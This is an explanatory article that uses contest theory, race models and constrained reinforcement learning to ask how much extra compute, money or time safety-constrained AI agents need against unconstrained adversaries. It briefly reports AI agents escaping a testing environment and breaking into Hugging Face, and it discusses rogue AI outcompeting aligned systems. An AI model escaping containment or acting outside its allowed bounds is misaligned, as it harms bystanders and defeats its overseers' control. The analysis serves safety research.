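# Do safety constraints put AI agents at a lasting resource disadvantage against unconstrained adversaries?

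## What the question asks

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that assesses a situation, then chooses and carries out actions using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers put safety constraints on many agents, which are rules that limit what an agent may do in order to prevent harm, even when breaking a rule would help the agent win. Criminals, hostile states and AI systems that have escaped human control don't have to follow such rules. When a constrained agent competes with an unconstrained one of equal skill, it may need more computing power, money or time to reach the same result. The dispute is over how much more it needs and whether the disadvantage is lasting, meaning that it persists as both sides gain resources, skill and time to adapt.

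Suppose one AI agent is trying to copy patient records from a hospital group's network of thirty computers, and another is trying to stop it. Both run on the same model, with the same tools and budget. The attacker has no rules, while the defender may not damage bystanders' machines or deceive people, and must get a human's approval before any serious step. The attacker sends its traffic through a hijacked server at a dental practice. Wiping that server would end the attack, but the defender has to leave it alone because it belongs to a bystander. The attacker then e-mails a nurse in the name of the IT department and gets a password. The defender could pose as an accomplice to draw out whoever launched the attack, but that would mean deceiving a person. When the attacker enters the pharmacy system, the defender moves to cut that system off but has to wait nine minutes for the manager on call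 to pick up the phone, and the attacker keeps working in the meantime.

The hospital example is invented, but researchers already run roughly similar contests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same practice network at the same time. The attacker gets an entry point and a list of goals and finds its own way from machine to machine, while the defender hardens those machines, watches for intruders and responds to them.

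### Contests and resources

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agentic systems as combining an AI model with outside tools, data, memory and planning steps, and relying on the model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions.

In an adversarial contest, each side succeeds by making the other fail, unlike in an exam, where the questions stay the same however well the candidate does. A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. The fight over the hospital's records is close to zero-sum for the two agents, but not for everyone else, because the dental practice can lose its server and a ward its drug charts whichever agent wins. Safety constraints exist largely to protect such third parties, and an agent that cared only about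 winning would have no reason to adopt them.

Security professionals call the attacking side of an exercise the red team and the defending side the blue team. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the red team as a group authorized to imitate a real adversary. Its blue team must defend against the red team over a significant period in a realistic working setting, and a neutral white team referees.

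Both sides spend resources. Compute, meaning computing power, allows longer reasoning and more attempts, and money pays for both compute and people. Time can be scarce for either side; Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave some of their contests a fixed sixty minutes. A side can also run many copies of one model. The same team compared a single defending agent at a network bottleneck with one agent on every machine, and with a single agent that had full control of all the machines. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, quote an industry analyst who points out that running security agents beside ordinary ones creates a new computing load.

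Access to capable models is a separate resource, and money does not always buy it. The other resources are not freely interchangeable either. The hospital's defender could run a thousand more copies of itself and still wait nine minutes for the manager, whereas a second manager on call might halve the delay. The resource multiple is how many times the unconstrained side's resources the constrained side needs for an even chance, so it has to be given for a specific resource.

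### Four kinds of safety constraint

The simplest constraint forbids an action outright, so the agent does not weigh the action against what it would gain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a list of "hard constraints" on Claude's behaviour, including that Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. The hospital defender's ban on damaging bystanders' machines works the same way.

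A limit on total harm or risk allows any type of action but caps the combined harm or risk of all actions taken. Suppose the defender may run at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging any outside machine over the whole contest, and each probe of a shared server carries a risk of one in ten thousand. The defender can then make about ten probes. It needs to use them where they help most, because if it wastes them early, it will have none left when the attacker makes its real move.

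Some rules permit an action but make the agent ask first. CyberScoop reported that the guidance from the Australian centre and its partner agencies calls for human approval of high-impact actions, and for the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. The main disadvantage is delay. The delay is also predictable because the designers settle the list beforehand, and an opponent who learns the list can steer the defender towards actions that need approval.

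Developers also train models to decline certain requests, whoever makes them. Providers often add filters that block requests from outside the model, and customers may not be able to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by an autonomous agent that the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in July 2026. Bomey and Sabin later identified the intruders as OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment. When Hugging Face's staff submitted records of the attack to commercial models for analysis, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This kind of constraint differs from a ban on harming bystanders because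 it depends on how a request looks, which may have little to do with the harm the request would cause, and because the side it hindered had not written the rule and could not waive it.

A constraint of any of these kinds puts an agent at a disadvantage in a contest only if it is binding, meaning it excludes an action the agent would otherwise take. Otherwise it is slack. The ban on touching bystanders' machines was slack until the attacker moved into the dental practice. An adaptive adversary, one that learns the other side's constraints and acts to exploit them, will try to make slack rules binding in this way. Whether a rule is binding also depends on its wording. For example, a rule against deceiving people still allows the defender to set up a decoy server that fools only the attacking software.

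Some limits are operational constraints, which come from the job itself rather than from safety rules. The hospital's defender has to keep the wards' computers running while it repairs them, and a defender with no safety rules would have to do the same.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The hospital's defender has three disadvantages against its opponent: someone had to do the work of making it safe, it has to follow its rules while it fights, and it has to defend rather than attack. People who argue about whether safe AI will be able to withstand unconstrained adversaries often consider only one of these disadvantages, or combine them without noticing.

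Making an AI system safe has a cost even before the system faces an adversary, usually called the alignment tax. An aligned system is one that reliably does what its developers or users intend. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This cost can be developers' time, extra compute or lost performance. The tax could range from zero, where alignment doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a maximum, where aligning the system destroys all of its performance and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to LessWrong's entry, the truth probably lies somewhere between. The entry also describes two responses distinguished by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (in a 2020 talk, according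 to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*). Companies and governments can find the will to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it by advancing methods that are already easy to align or making existing methods easier to align.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the tax mathematically. Rival developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer that spends Y compute on performance and X on safety gets performance p = B·Y^β and safety s = A·X^α·p^(−θ). The constants A, B, α and β describe how productive the spending is, and θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable, so a high θ means a heavy tax. If θ is zero, more capable systems are no harder to make safe, and if it is negative, they are easier. In either case the tax may vanish. The paper suggests this could happen where customers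 will buy only products that are both safe and good, as with self-driving cars. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also considers whether alignment work might make systems more useful on balance.

The formula also gives a first idea of what would make a tax last. To keep the same safety level while using more compute for performance, a developer must raise X in proportion to Y^(θβ/α). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling the compute for performance means quadrupling the compute for safety, so safety takes a growing share of total compute. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling requires only about 1.4 times as much compute for safety, so its share shrinks. Nobody knows which case describes real systems. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety grows with compute along a curve of this shape, but acknowledge that far less research supports this assumption than supports the corresponding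 one for performance.

Obeying a constraint during the contest can also disadvantage an agent, by ruling out a helpful move or delaying it until it is too late. This loss depends on the situations the agent meets, not on how much was spent to align it. For example, an agent that was aligned at no expense can still lose to an opponent that hides behind bystanders. There may be no such loss, even if alignment was expensive, when the agent never meets a situation in which its rules restrict it.

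Role asymmetry is a difference in the resources each side needs because one attacks and the other defends, whatever rules they follow. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the "many-to-one" problem, in which the defender must secure many weak points while the attacker needs only one. If each of the hospital's thirty computers independently has a 2 percent chance of an open hole, the chance that at least one does is about 45 percent. Operational constraints count as role asymmetry when they fall on the defender because of its job.

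Each of the three disadvantages can occur alone. Jensen and colleagues model a race with only an alignment tax. The developers make sacrifices for safety while they build, but nobody attacks or defends anything, and no rule restricts their moves. A constraint is the only disadvantage for a human red team in a refereed exercise whose rules put a live patient database out of bounds, because the team is attacking and nobody had to align its members. A defender's burden occurs alone when two copies of the same unconstrained agent fight over a network and a coin toss decides which one defends it.

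Experimenters can use this separation to remove a disadvantage from the comparison. In the head-to-head matches of *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), two AI models each attack and defend on identical vulnerable services. Because both have the same defensive burden, the difference between attacking and defending cannot explain why one wins.

Outside the laboratory, the disadvantages of being constrained and of defending tend to occur together. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a defensive AI would have to stay within the law because its owners are liable for what it does, while a hostile AI could spread to hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. But the constrained side isn't always the defender. For example, a police agency that breaks into a criminal network under a warrant is a constrained attacker facing an unconstrained defender. The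 same post points out that a lawful AI may have resources its opponent lacks, such as money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Those would offset a disadvantage without reducing the burden of the rules themselves.

### Why the answer matters

Several proposals for avoiding an AI catastrophe rely on safe systems to stop dangerous ones. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, hopes for a world in which aligned AIs heavily outnumber misaligned ones. The playbook treats a large alignment tax and an advantage for attackers as separate ways that hope could fail. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Karnofsky imagines a company that uses its aligned systems to help governments and others detect and defend against less careful developers' unaligned systems. Governments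 and industry are moving in a similar direction for nearer threats. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) urges the United States to build AI that can fight back against malicious uses of AI. The Record reported that Britain's Cyber Shield plan would pair red agents that probe critical national infrastructure for weaknesses with blue agents that defend it in real time.

How far safe systems must outnumber dangerous ones depends on the resource multiple. A modest lead in compute would cover a multiple of 1.2, but if the multiple were fifty, a coalition could hold most of the world's computing power and still lose. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* asks whether the AIs on the human side would have to be "unencumbered enough" to match a rogue one, and whether people who insisted on systems that follow simple instructions would lose to an opponent acting at superhuman speed.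 The post contrasts this worry with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, under which aligned AI could compete for influence as effectively as unaligned AI. If the worry is right, defenders would face pressure to loosen the rules on their own strongest systems during an emergency, when a mistake by one of them could do the most damage.

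## How to measure the disadvantage as a resource multiple

If two copies of the same agent compete with equal compute budgets, and neither has the easier role, each should win about half the time. Suppose one copy now has to obey a safety constraint and wins only a third of its contests. The lower win rate shows that the constraint puts it at a disadvantage, but not how much extra compute would make up for it. To find out, an experimenter could keep the unconstrained agent's budget fixed and raise the constrained agent's budget until each wins half the time again. The constrained agent's budget divided by the unconstrained agent's is then the resource multiple for compute.

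The two agents in this experiment are a matched pair, alike in every respect except the constraint. If they differed in other ways, the multiple would also reflect differences in skill or the burden of defending. The multiple measures the disadvantage from the whole constraint, whereas a shadow price measures how much more reward an agent could earn if its constraint were loosened by one unit.

Repeating the experiment at every scale would be expensive, and nobody can run it on systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can instead combine a few measurements with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the two sides' resources. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) treats battles, election campaigns, lawsuits and sibling rivalries as contests of this kind. Some contest success functions use the ratio of the two sides'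 resources, and others use the difference.

### Contests that depend on the ratio of resources

The best-known ratio formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In it, each side turns its resources into strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) analyses the general version, in which a contestant's strength depends on its effort, how efficiently it uses that effort and how steeply strength rises with effort.

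Suppose the unconstrained side has resources S and strength S^α. The exponent α describes how strongly strength responds to resources. If α is 1, doubling the resources doubles the strength, while if α is 0.5, doubling them adds only about 41 percent. The constrained side has resources R, but its constraint leaves it with only a fraction a of the strength it would otherwise have, so its strength is aR^α. Its chance of winning is

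p = aR^α / (aR^α + S^α).

The two sides have an even chance when their strengths are equal, so aR^α = S^α. Rearranging gives the resource multiple, R/S = a^(−1/α). If the constraint halves the agent's strength (a = 0.5), the multiple is 4 when α is 0.5, 2 when α is 1 and 1.41 when α is 2.

| Strength left under the constraint (a) | Chance of winning with equal resources | Multiple if α = 0.5 | Multiple if α = 1 | Multiple if α = 2 |
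|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 100 | 10 | 3.16 |

Constraints that lower the win rate equally can have very different multiples, because the multiple depends on how much additional resources improve the win rate. If they improve it a lot, a modest increase makes up for the lost strength, but if they barely help, the constrained side needs a much larger increase.

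An experimenter can estimate a by running contests between a matched pair with equal resources and measuring the win rate p, since a = p/(1 − p). To estimate α, the experimenter can run contests between unconstrained copies of the same agent with unequal budgets. For example, if the copy with twice the budget wins two-thirds of the contests, α is 1.

Tullock's formula is a sensible default on theoretical grounds. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the justifications for contest functions into four types, including derivations from random noise and from axioms, and find that all four can produce the family to which the formula belongs. But this doesn't show that a fight over a hospital network follows it. The derivation also assumes that *a* stays the same however large the two sides become. If a rule matters more in large contests than in small ones, a multiple measured in small contests will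 be too low.

Some constraints use up resources instead of making the agent less effective with them. If the hospital's defender spends a fifth of its compute checking its own actions against the rules, it has only 0.8R left for the contest. The multiple is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, whatever the value of α.

Military theorists derived similar formulas by studying how two forces wear each other down. Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov did this independently during the First World War. Lanchester's linear law describes hand-to-hand fighting, in which each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time. A force's strength is its number of soldiers multiplied by each soldier's fighting ability, so a force whose soldiers are half as effective needs twice as many to match its opponent.

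The square law applies when every member of a force can aim at any member of the other, so each side's rate of loss is proportional to the number of its enemies. If the constrained side has R agents, its opponents have S, and each constrained agent does half as much damage as an unconstrained one, the rates of loss are dR/dt = −kS and dS/dt = −0.5kR, where k is the rate at which one unconstrained agent disables opponents. The quantity 0.5R² − S² stays constant during the fight, and the sides are evenly matched only if it starts at zero. The constrained side therefore needs √2, or about 1.41, times as many agents as its opponents. The multiple is less than 2 because a larger force both does more damage and has more members to absorb damage. Analysts who expect a mixture of the two kinds of fighting sometimes use an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, which gives a multiple of 1.59.

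Lanchester's linear and square laws thus give the same multiples as Tullock's formula with α at 1 and 2. But Lanchester's laws leave out luck, so a side slightly above parity always wins, whereas under Tullock's formula it wins slightly more than half the time. It is also unclear how well either law describes AI agents. The linear law roughly fits defending copies that each guard one machine, while the square law is closer for copies that can all act against one intruder. A permission rule that confined every copy to its own machine would remove the benefit of concentrating them without making any single copy less capable. Both laws also assume that losses build up gradually, but an attacker who needs to copy the patient records only once may win before either side has worn the other down.

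### Skill ratings and ceilings

Developers of game-playing AI usually measure skill with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A player rated 100 points below an opponent can expect to score about 36 percent. Suppose a constraint lowers an agent's rating by 100 points and each doubling of resources adds 50. The agent needs two doublings to recover, or four times the resources, so the multiple is 4. If every doubling adds the same number of points, the number of doublings needed is the rating loss divided by the gain per doubling, and the multiple grows exponentially with the loss. At 50 points per doubling, a 300-point loss would require six doublings, which is a multiple of 64.

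*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) shows that if Elo ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of a resource, playing strength is a power of that resource, as in Tullock's contest formula. For training compute, the paper reports exponents of 0.55 for the board games Connect Four and Pentago and about 1.3 for Hex. With these exponents, an agent whose strength was halved by a constraint would need about 3.5 times as much training compute to make up the loss in the first two games, and about 1.7 times as much in Hex.

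In Connect Four and Pentago, the ratings stopped rising once the agents came close to perfect play. Such a ceiling can remove a disadvantage or make it insurmountable. If a constraint still allows perfect play, both agents eventually reach the same level, and the unconstrained agent gains nothing from further resources. If the constraint excludes a move that perfect play needs, the constrained agent levels off lower down, and the multiple it needs under the same constraint can be finite or infinite depending on the opponent. Suppose its rating can never exceed 2,000. Some finite multiple will bring it level with an opponent rated 1,900, but against one rated 2,100 its average score can't exceed 36 percent however much compute it has, so the multiple is infinite.

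The hospital defender's disadvantage depends largely on whether the rules leave another way to get the same result. The defender isn't allowed to wipe the dental practice's server, but it may be able to block traffic from that server at the hospital's own firewall. If the attacker then moves to another hijacked machine, the defender can block that one too, with more work. The multiple is finite as long as the defender can, with enough extra resources, substitute permitted actions for the forbidden one. If only wiping the server would stop the attack, extra resources don't help.

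### Delays that extra copies cannot shorten

Approval rules can have a finite and an infinite multiple at the same time. Suppose each of the defender's actions takes 10 seconds, and 5 percent of them also wait 600 seconds for a human's approval. The average time per action is 10 + 0.05 × 600 = 40 seconds. An opponent that never waits takes 10 seconds per action, so the defender needs four copies to complete as many actions in the same time.

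This calculation assumes each copy sits idle while it waits. An agent that did other useful work in the meantime would need few extra copies. The calculation also assumes the managers can keep up with the requests. Four copies would ask for approval once every 200 seconds, and if each request takes 600 seconds of a manager's time, at least three managers must be on duty. With only one, requests would pile up and most of the extra copies would be waiting too. If an adaptive adversary raises the share of actions that need approval from 5 to 20 percent, the average time per action rises to 130 seconds and the defender needs thirteen copies.

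Extra copies of the agent don't shorten any single wait, such as the hospital manager's nine minutes. If the attacker can finish copying the patient records during one wait, no number of extra copies would be enough, so the multiple for copies is infinite. Cutting the wait from 600 seconds to 60, perhaps by having a manager watch the screen all night, could save the records and would also reduce the average time per action to 13 seconds.

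Delays also matter in races between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI labs with a difference formula, so a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize depend on how many months before its rivals it arrives. With the values Gan chooses, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. In the model, the race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and takes 18 months at full speed. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability.

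Suppose safety testing adds a fixed delay after the research, which extra compute cannot shorten. To arrive on schedule, the lab has to finish its research earlier by the same amount. In an 18-month race, Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that this takes about 2.2 times the research compute for a 4-month delay and nearly 20 times for a 12-month delay. A lab cannot make up an 18-month delay, because its research would have to take no time. The 18-month length comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measurement. In a longer race, making up the same delays would take less extra compute.

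### Whether the gap holds, shrinks or compounds

A multiple measured today does not show whether the disadvantage will last. Under Tullock's formula, the disadvantage lasts if a and α stay fixed, because the multiple then stays constant as both sides grow. If the multiple is 2, a constrained defender needs twenty machines against an adversary's ten, and twenty million against ten million.

A fixed overhead can make the gap shrink as both sides grow. For example, if a safety monitor takes ten machines to run however large the defender is, the defender needs twenty machines to match an adversary with ten, a multiple of 2. To match an adversary with a thousand, it needs 1,010, a multiple of 1.01. Learning can also shrink the gap. As the constrained side finds permitted substitutes for forbidden actions, a rises towards 1. If a goes from 0.5 to 0.95 while α is 1, the multiple falls from 2 to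 about 1.05. But the adversary is learning too, and may find new situations in which the rules are binding.

The gap compounds if a constraint slows the growth of a side's resources. Suppose two AI systems reinvest their earnings, and one of them turns down the fifth of its returns that would come from harming people. Its resources grow by 8 percent a year while its rival's grow by 10 percent. If they start with equal resources, the rival has about 1.2 times as much after 10 years and 2.5 times as much after 50. If α is 1 and the constraint has no other effect, the slower system's chance of winning a contest falls to 45 percent after 10 years and 29 percent after 50. A constrained side that began with twice its rival's resources would lose its lead after about 38 years. The multiple for starting resources therefore depends on when the contest takes place. These figures assume that the growth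 rates hold for decades, which they won't if the rival runs out of profitable investments or provokes the authorities into shutting it down.

A widening gap in resources does not necessarily widen the gap in results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, which benefits only from improvements in hardware and algorithms that everyone shares. It proves that the performance gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On measures without a limit, assuming reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The choice of measure therefore matters. In chess, the strongest engines can keep improving, but a cheap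 smartphone already beats any human champion, so the extra strength makes no difference if the goal is to beat a human.

When the job has a fixed standard, such as blocking every attack on a known list, a constrained defender may fall ever further behind in compute and still come close to a perfect score. In a direct contest, the standard rises as the opponent improves. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a winner-takes-all prize can keep going to the side with more compute even after its lead in performance has become tiny. They also warn that a gap that eventually closes usually widens first, possibly for a long time. Seeing constrained agents fall behind over a few years therefore doesn't show that the disadvantage will last.

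### When rivals choose their own restraint

The calculations so far take the constraint as given. But developers consider their rivals when choosing how tightly to constrain their own systems. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models this choice as a Tullock contest with a shared danger.

Each of N players picks a level x. For AI, x is how much the system may do independently, so a high x means little restraint. If any player's x crosses a threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. No player knows where the threshold is, so the probability of catastrophe depends only on the highest x chosen. If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability x_i^α / Σ_j x_j^α. Every player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe. Otherwise, the payoff is π_i for player i if it wins and 0 for each player that doesn't.

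Polborn looks for pure-strategy equilibria, in which each player makes a definite choice and none could do better by changing only its own. In every such equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint, even if they disagree sharply about how much risk victory is worth. The least careful player sets the risk for everyone, so a more careful player gives up some chance of winning and gets no safety in return. It does better by loosening its rules until they match the least careful player's.

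The most reckless player, the one with the highest π, determines which levels are possible. If that player would not gain by loosening its rules further, nobody else would either. With probability of catastrophe rising in a straight line with x, Polborn derives the risk in the safest equilibrium, provided it is below the maximum possible:

risk = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)].

If two players both value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, π is 0.1, and with an α of 3 the risk is about 7 percent. If one of them is replaced by a player who values winning at ten times the loss, the risk rises to about 56 percent. The cautious player accepts this risk because holding back alone would not reduce it.

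A high α, which makes the contest more decisive, also leads players to abandon restraint. With two cautious players, increasing α from 3 to 30 raises the risk from 7 to about 42 percent. Polborn proves that above some value of α the only equilibrium has no restraint, however little the players care about winning. This is consistent with the earlier result that a high α makes the multiple small, because Polborn's players cannot use resources to gain strength. A more careful player therefore cannot make up its lost strength, and when α is high, even a small shortfall makes defeat nearly certain. If strength depended on x multiplied by resources, a player who allowed its AI half as much independence as its rival did could restore an even chance with twice the rival's resources. But it would still be tempted to loosen its rules, because that would add strength without adding risk as long as its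 rival remained less careful.

According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, several AI companies already allow this sort of matching in their safety frameworks, which let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. As in Polborn's model, the justification is that one more risky system adds little danger once a rival has released the first.

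Polborn's result assumes that restraint has no direct drawback except lost strength, and that everyone chooses at the same time. If players had to invest to loosen their rules, those who cared much less about winning could settle on a more cautious level than the rest, and a decisive contest would not necessarily eliminate restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also reaches a less bleak result by letting two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms that are level with each other both pause if their systems are not too far beyond what is safe, but race if they are further beyond it.

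Polborn's later paper with two University of Chicago researchers, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), presents a model in which safety does use up resources. Firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

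The two models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. In Polborn's 2025 model, the danger is greatest with two rivals, as long as no competitor values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With many rivals, slightly loosening the rules is less likely to decide who wins. In the 2026 model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of those resources to speed, which raises the risk. In Gan's model, labs also race harder as their number grows, assuming that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. Because the answer depends on how a model represents resources and danger, none of these results is a good basis for deciding how many AI developers there should be.

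There is more agreement about shared rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may welcome regulation that binds all of them, because it lets each spend more on safety without falling behind. Tullock's formula shows why neither side falls behind under a shared rule. If the same constraint multiplies both sides' strength by a, the factor cancels and the resource multiple returns to 1, though both sides are still less capable than they would be without the rule.

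How much one firm can achieve alone is less certain. According to the University of Chicago account, competitors should slow down if a firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. Gan finds a much weaker effect. When three labs race at full speed, each spends half of its compute on research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35 percent of compute, and the probability falls to 57 percent. If all three made that cut, it would fall to 6 percent. These percentages depend on illustrative assumptions, including that each lab picks one research share for the whole race and earns nothing from customers during it, so they are not forecasts. With a smaller prize, rivals in Gan's model can respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

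If every lab follows a safety rule, no lab is at a disadvantage to another for following it. But criminals attacking a hospital don't follow it, so the defender's resource multiple against them stays the same.

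## What constrained reinforcement learning says about the cost

The parity formula needs, as an input, the amount of strength a constraint removes. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, offers a way to derive that loss from the constraint itself. The loss can be calculated exactly in simple games, but in realistic ones it is hard to separate from the loss that comes from the agent having learned to play badly under the constraint.

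A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An agent's policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process also attaches a cost to some actions and sets a budget for the total. The agent then looks for the policy π that

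maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ B,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward, J_c(π) is the expected total cost and B is the budget. For the hospital's defender, the reward might be the number of patient records it protects, the cost the number of outside machines it damages, and the budget one in a thousand. Reward and cost stay separate, so no number of protected records makes up for exceeding the budget.

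### The price of a rule

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, λ, on each unit of cost. This gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − B).

The agent ignores the cost when its price is zero and incurs less of it as the price rises. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that for a single agent in a fixed environment, the right price gives exactly the best result possible within the budget, as long as some policy keeps the cost strictly below the budget. That price is the shadow price, the gain from loosening the constraint slightly, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

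A shadow price can be very high when an agent can barely comply. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that the price is at most 1/[ζ(1 − γ)], where ζ is the margin by which the most careful possible policy beats the requirement and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. The limit holds because the agent could always switch to the most careful policy, so the price multiplied by the margin can't exceed the reward it would lose by switching. If γ is 0.99 and each step earns at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the price is at most 10 with a margin of 10 and at most 1,000 with a margin of 0.1.

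A slack constraint has a shadow price of zero, because the agent's preferred policy already stays within the budget. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves a version of this for tasks that go on indefinitely. If an optimal policy stays strictly under one of its budgets, the shadow price of that budget tends to zero.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a limit on rock

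In a contest, the opponent also chooses. A player's optimal value in a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

v(X) = max over x in X of [min over y in Y of u(x, y)].

Here X and Y are the sets of strategies available to the player and the opponent, and u is the player's payoff. Suppose a rule restricts the player to a subset X′ of X. The player can guarantee any payoff with X that it can guarantee with X′, so v(X′) cannot exceed v(X). The two are equal if X′ still contains an optimal strategy.

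This proof holds only if the rule limits the player's choices without changing the payoffs. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, makes the same distinction. It treats requirements such as following a set format as limits on the players' policies, because bonuses for compliance would make the game no longer zero-sum. The proof also fails in games that aren't zero-sum to begin with. For example, a hospital legally barred from paying ransoms may attract fewer extortionists.

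Rock-paper-scissors shows how large the loss can be. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and a rule caps one player's probability of choosing rock at c. That player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. It averages p − s against an opponent that always plays rock, s − r against one that always plays paper, and r − p against one that always plays scissors. The player can guarantee only the lowest of these three scores. They add up to zero, so the lowest is never above zero, and it equals zero only if the player chooses each move a third of the time.

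If the limit c on rock is below 1/3, the player's best strategy is to play rock with probability c, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors otherwise. This guarantees an average score of c − 1/3. No strategy guarantees more, because the opponent can play rock a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time. Against that opponent, a player who plays rock with probability r averages r − 1/3, however they split the rest between paper and scissors, and r can't exceed c.

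The value of the game to the constrained player is therefore c − 1/3 until c reaches 1/3, and zero beyond that, so a player banned from rock entirely loses an average of a third of a point per game. The shadow price is 1 while the rule is binding and 0 once it is slack.

That loss is against an adaptive adversary. Against an opponent that chooses all three moves equally often, every move scores zero on average, so the ban doesn't lower the player's score, and a test with such an opponent would wrongly suggest that the ban is harmless. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, the ban lowers the player's score by a full point per game, because the player could have won every time and now can at best tie. That is a bigger drop than against the adaptive adversary, but the player doesn't fall behind the opponent.

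The damage also depends on how the contest ends. Suppose one player can never choose rock, and the players replay ties until one of them wins. The opponent can bring its chance of winning as close to 100 percent as it likes by playing scissors nearly every time and rock very occasionally. If the constrained player chooses scissors, it ties until the opponent plays rock. If it chooses paper, it almost always loses to scissors.

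| Highest permitted probability of rock | Value per game | Chance of winning if ties are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 0% |
| 0.01 | −0.32 | 10% |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 28% |
| 0.2 | −0.13 | 39% |
| 1/3 or more | 0 | 50% |

A small exception to the ban makes a large difference in the replayed game. Permission to play rock once in a hundred rounds raises the chance of winning from zero to about 10 percent, because the opponent can no longer play scissors without risk. A player under the full ban would still lose with a thousand times the compute, because working out the optimal strategy takes only simple arithmetic.

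### Opponents that attack the rule

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can make rock more tempting to a player who is forbidden to choose it, but can't force that choice. In a game with many states, the opponent can also push the player into a state where the player can't avoid breaking the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes an adversary that attacks the agent's reward from one that tries to make the agent violate its constraint.

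Li and colleagues model the problem as a constrained zero-sum Markov game, which adds an opponent and a safety rule to a Markov decision process. In some states, the agent hasn't broken the rule, but the opponent can force it to. Suppose the hospital's defender must keep at least one of two pharmacy servers running, one has already failed, and the attacker has taken control of the other. The defender still satisfies the rule, but the attacker can shut down the last server whatever the defender does. Li and colleagues use the term "robust invariant set" for the states from which an agent can stay safe against any opponent. To keep its safety guarantee, the agent has to stay within that set, not just obey the rule at the current step.

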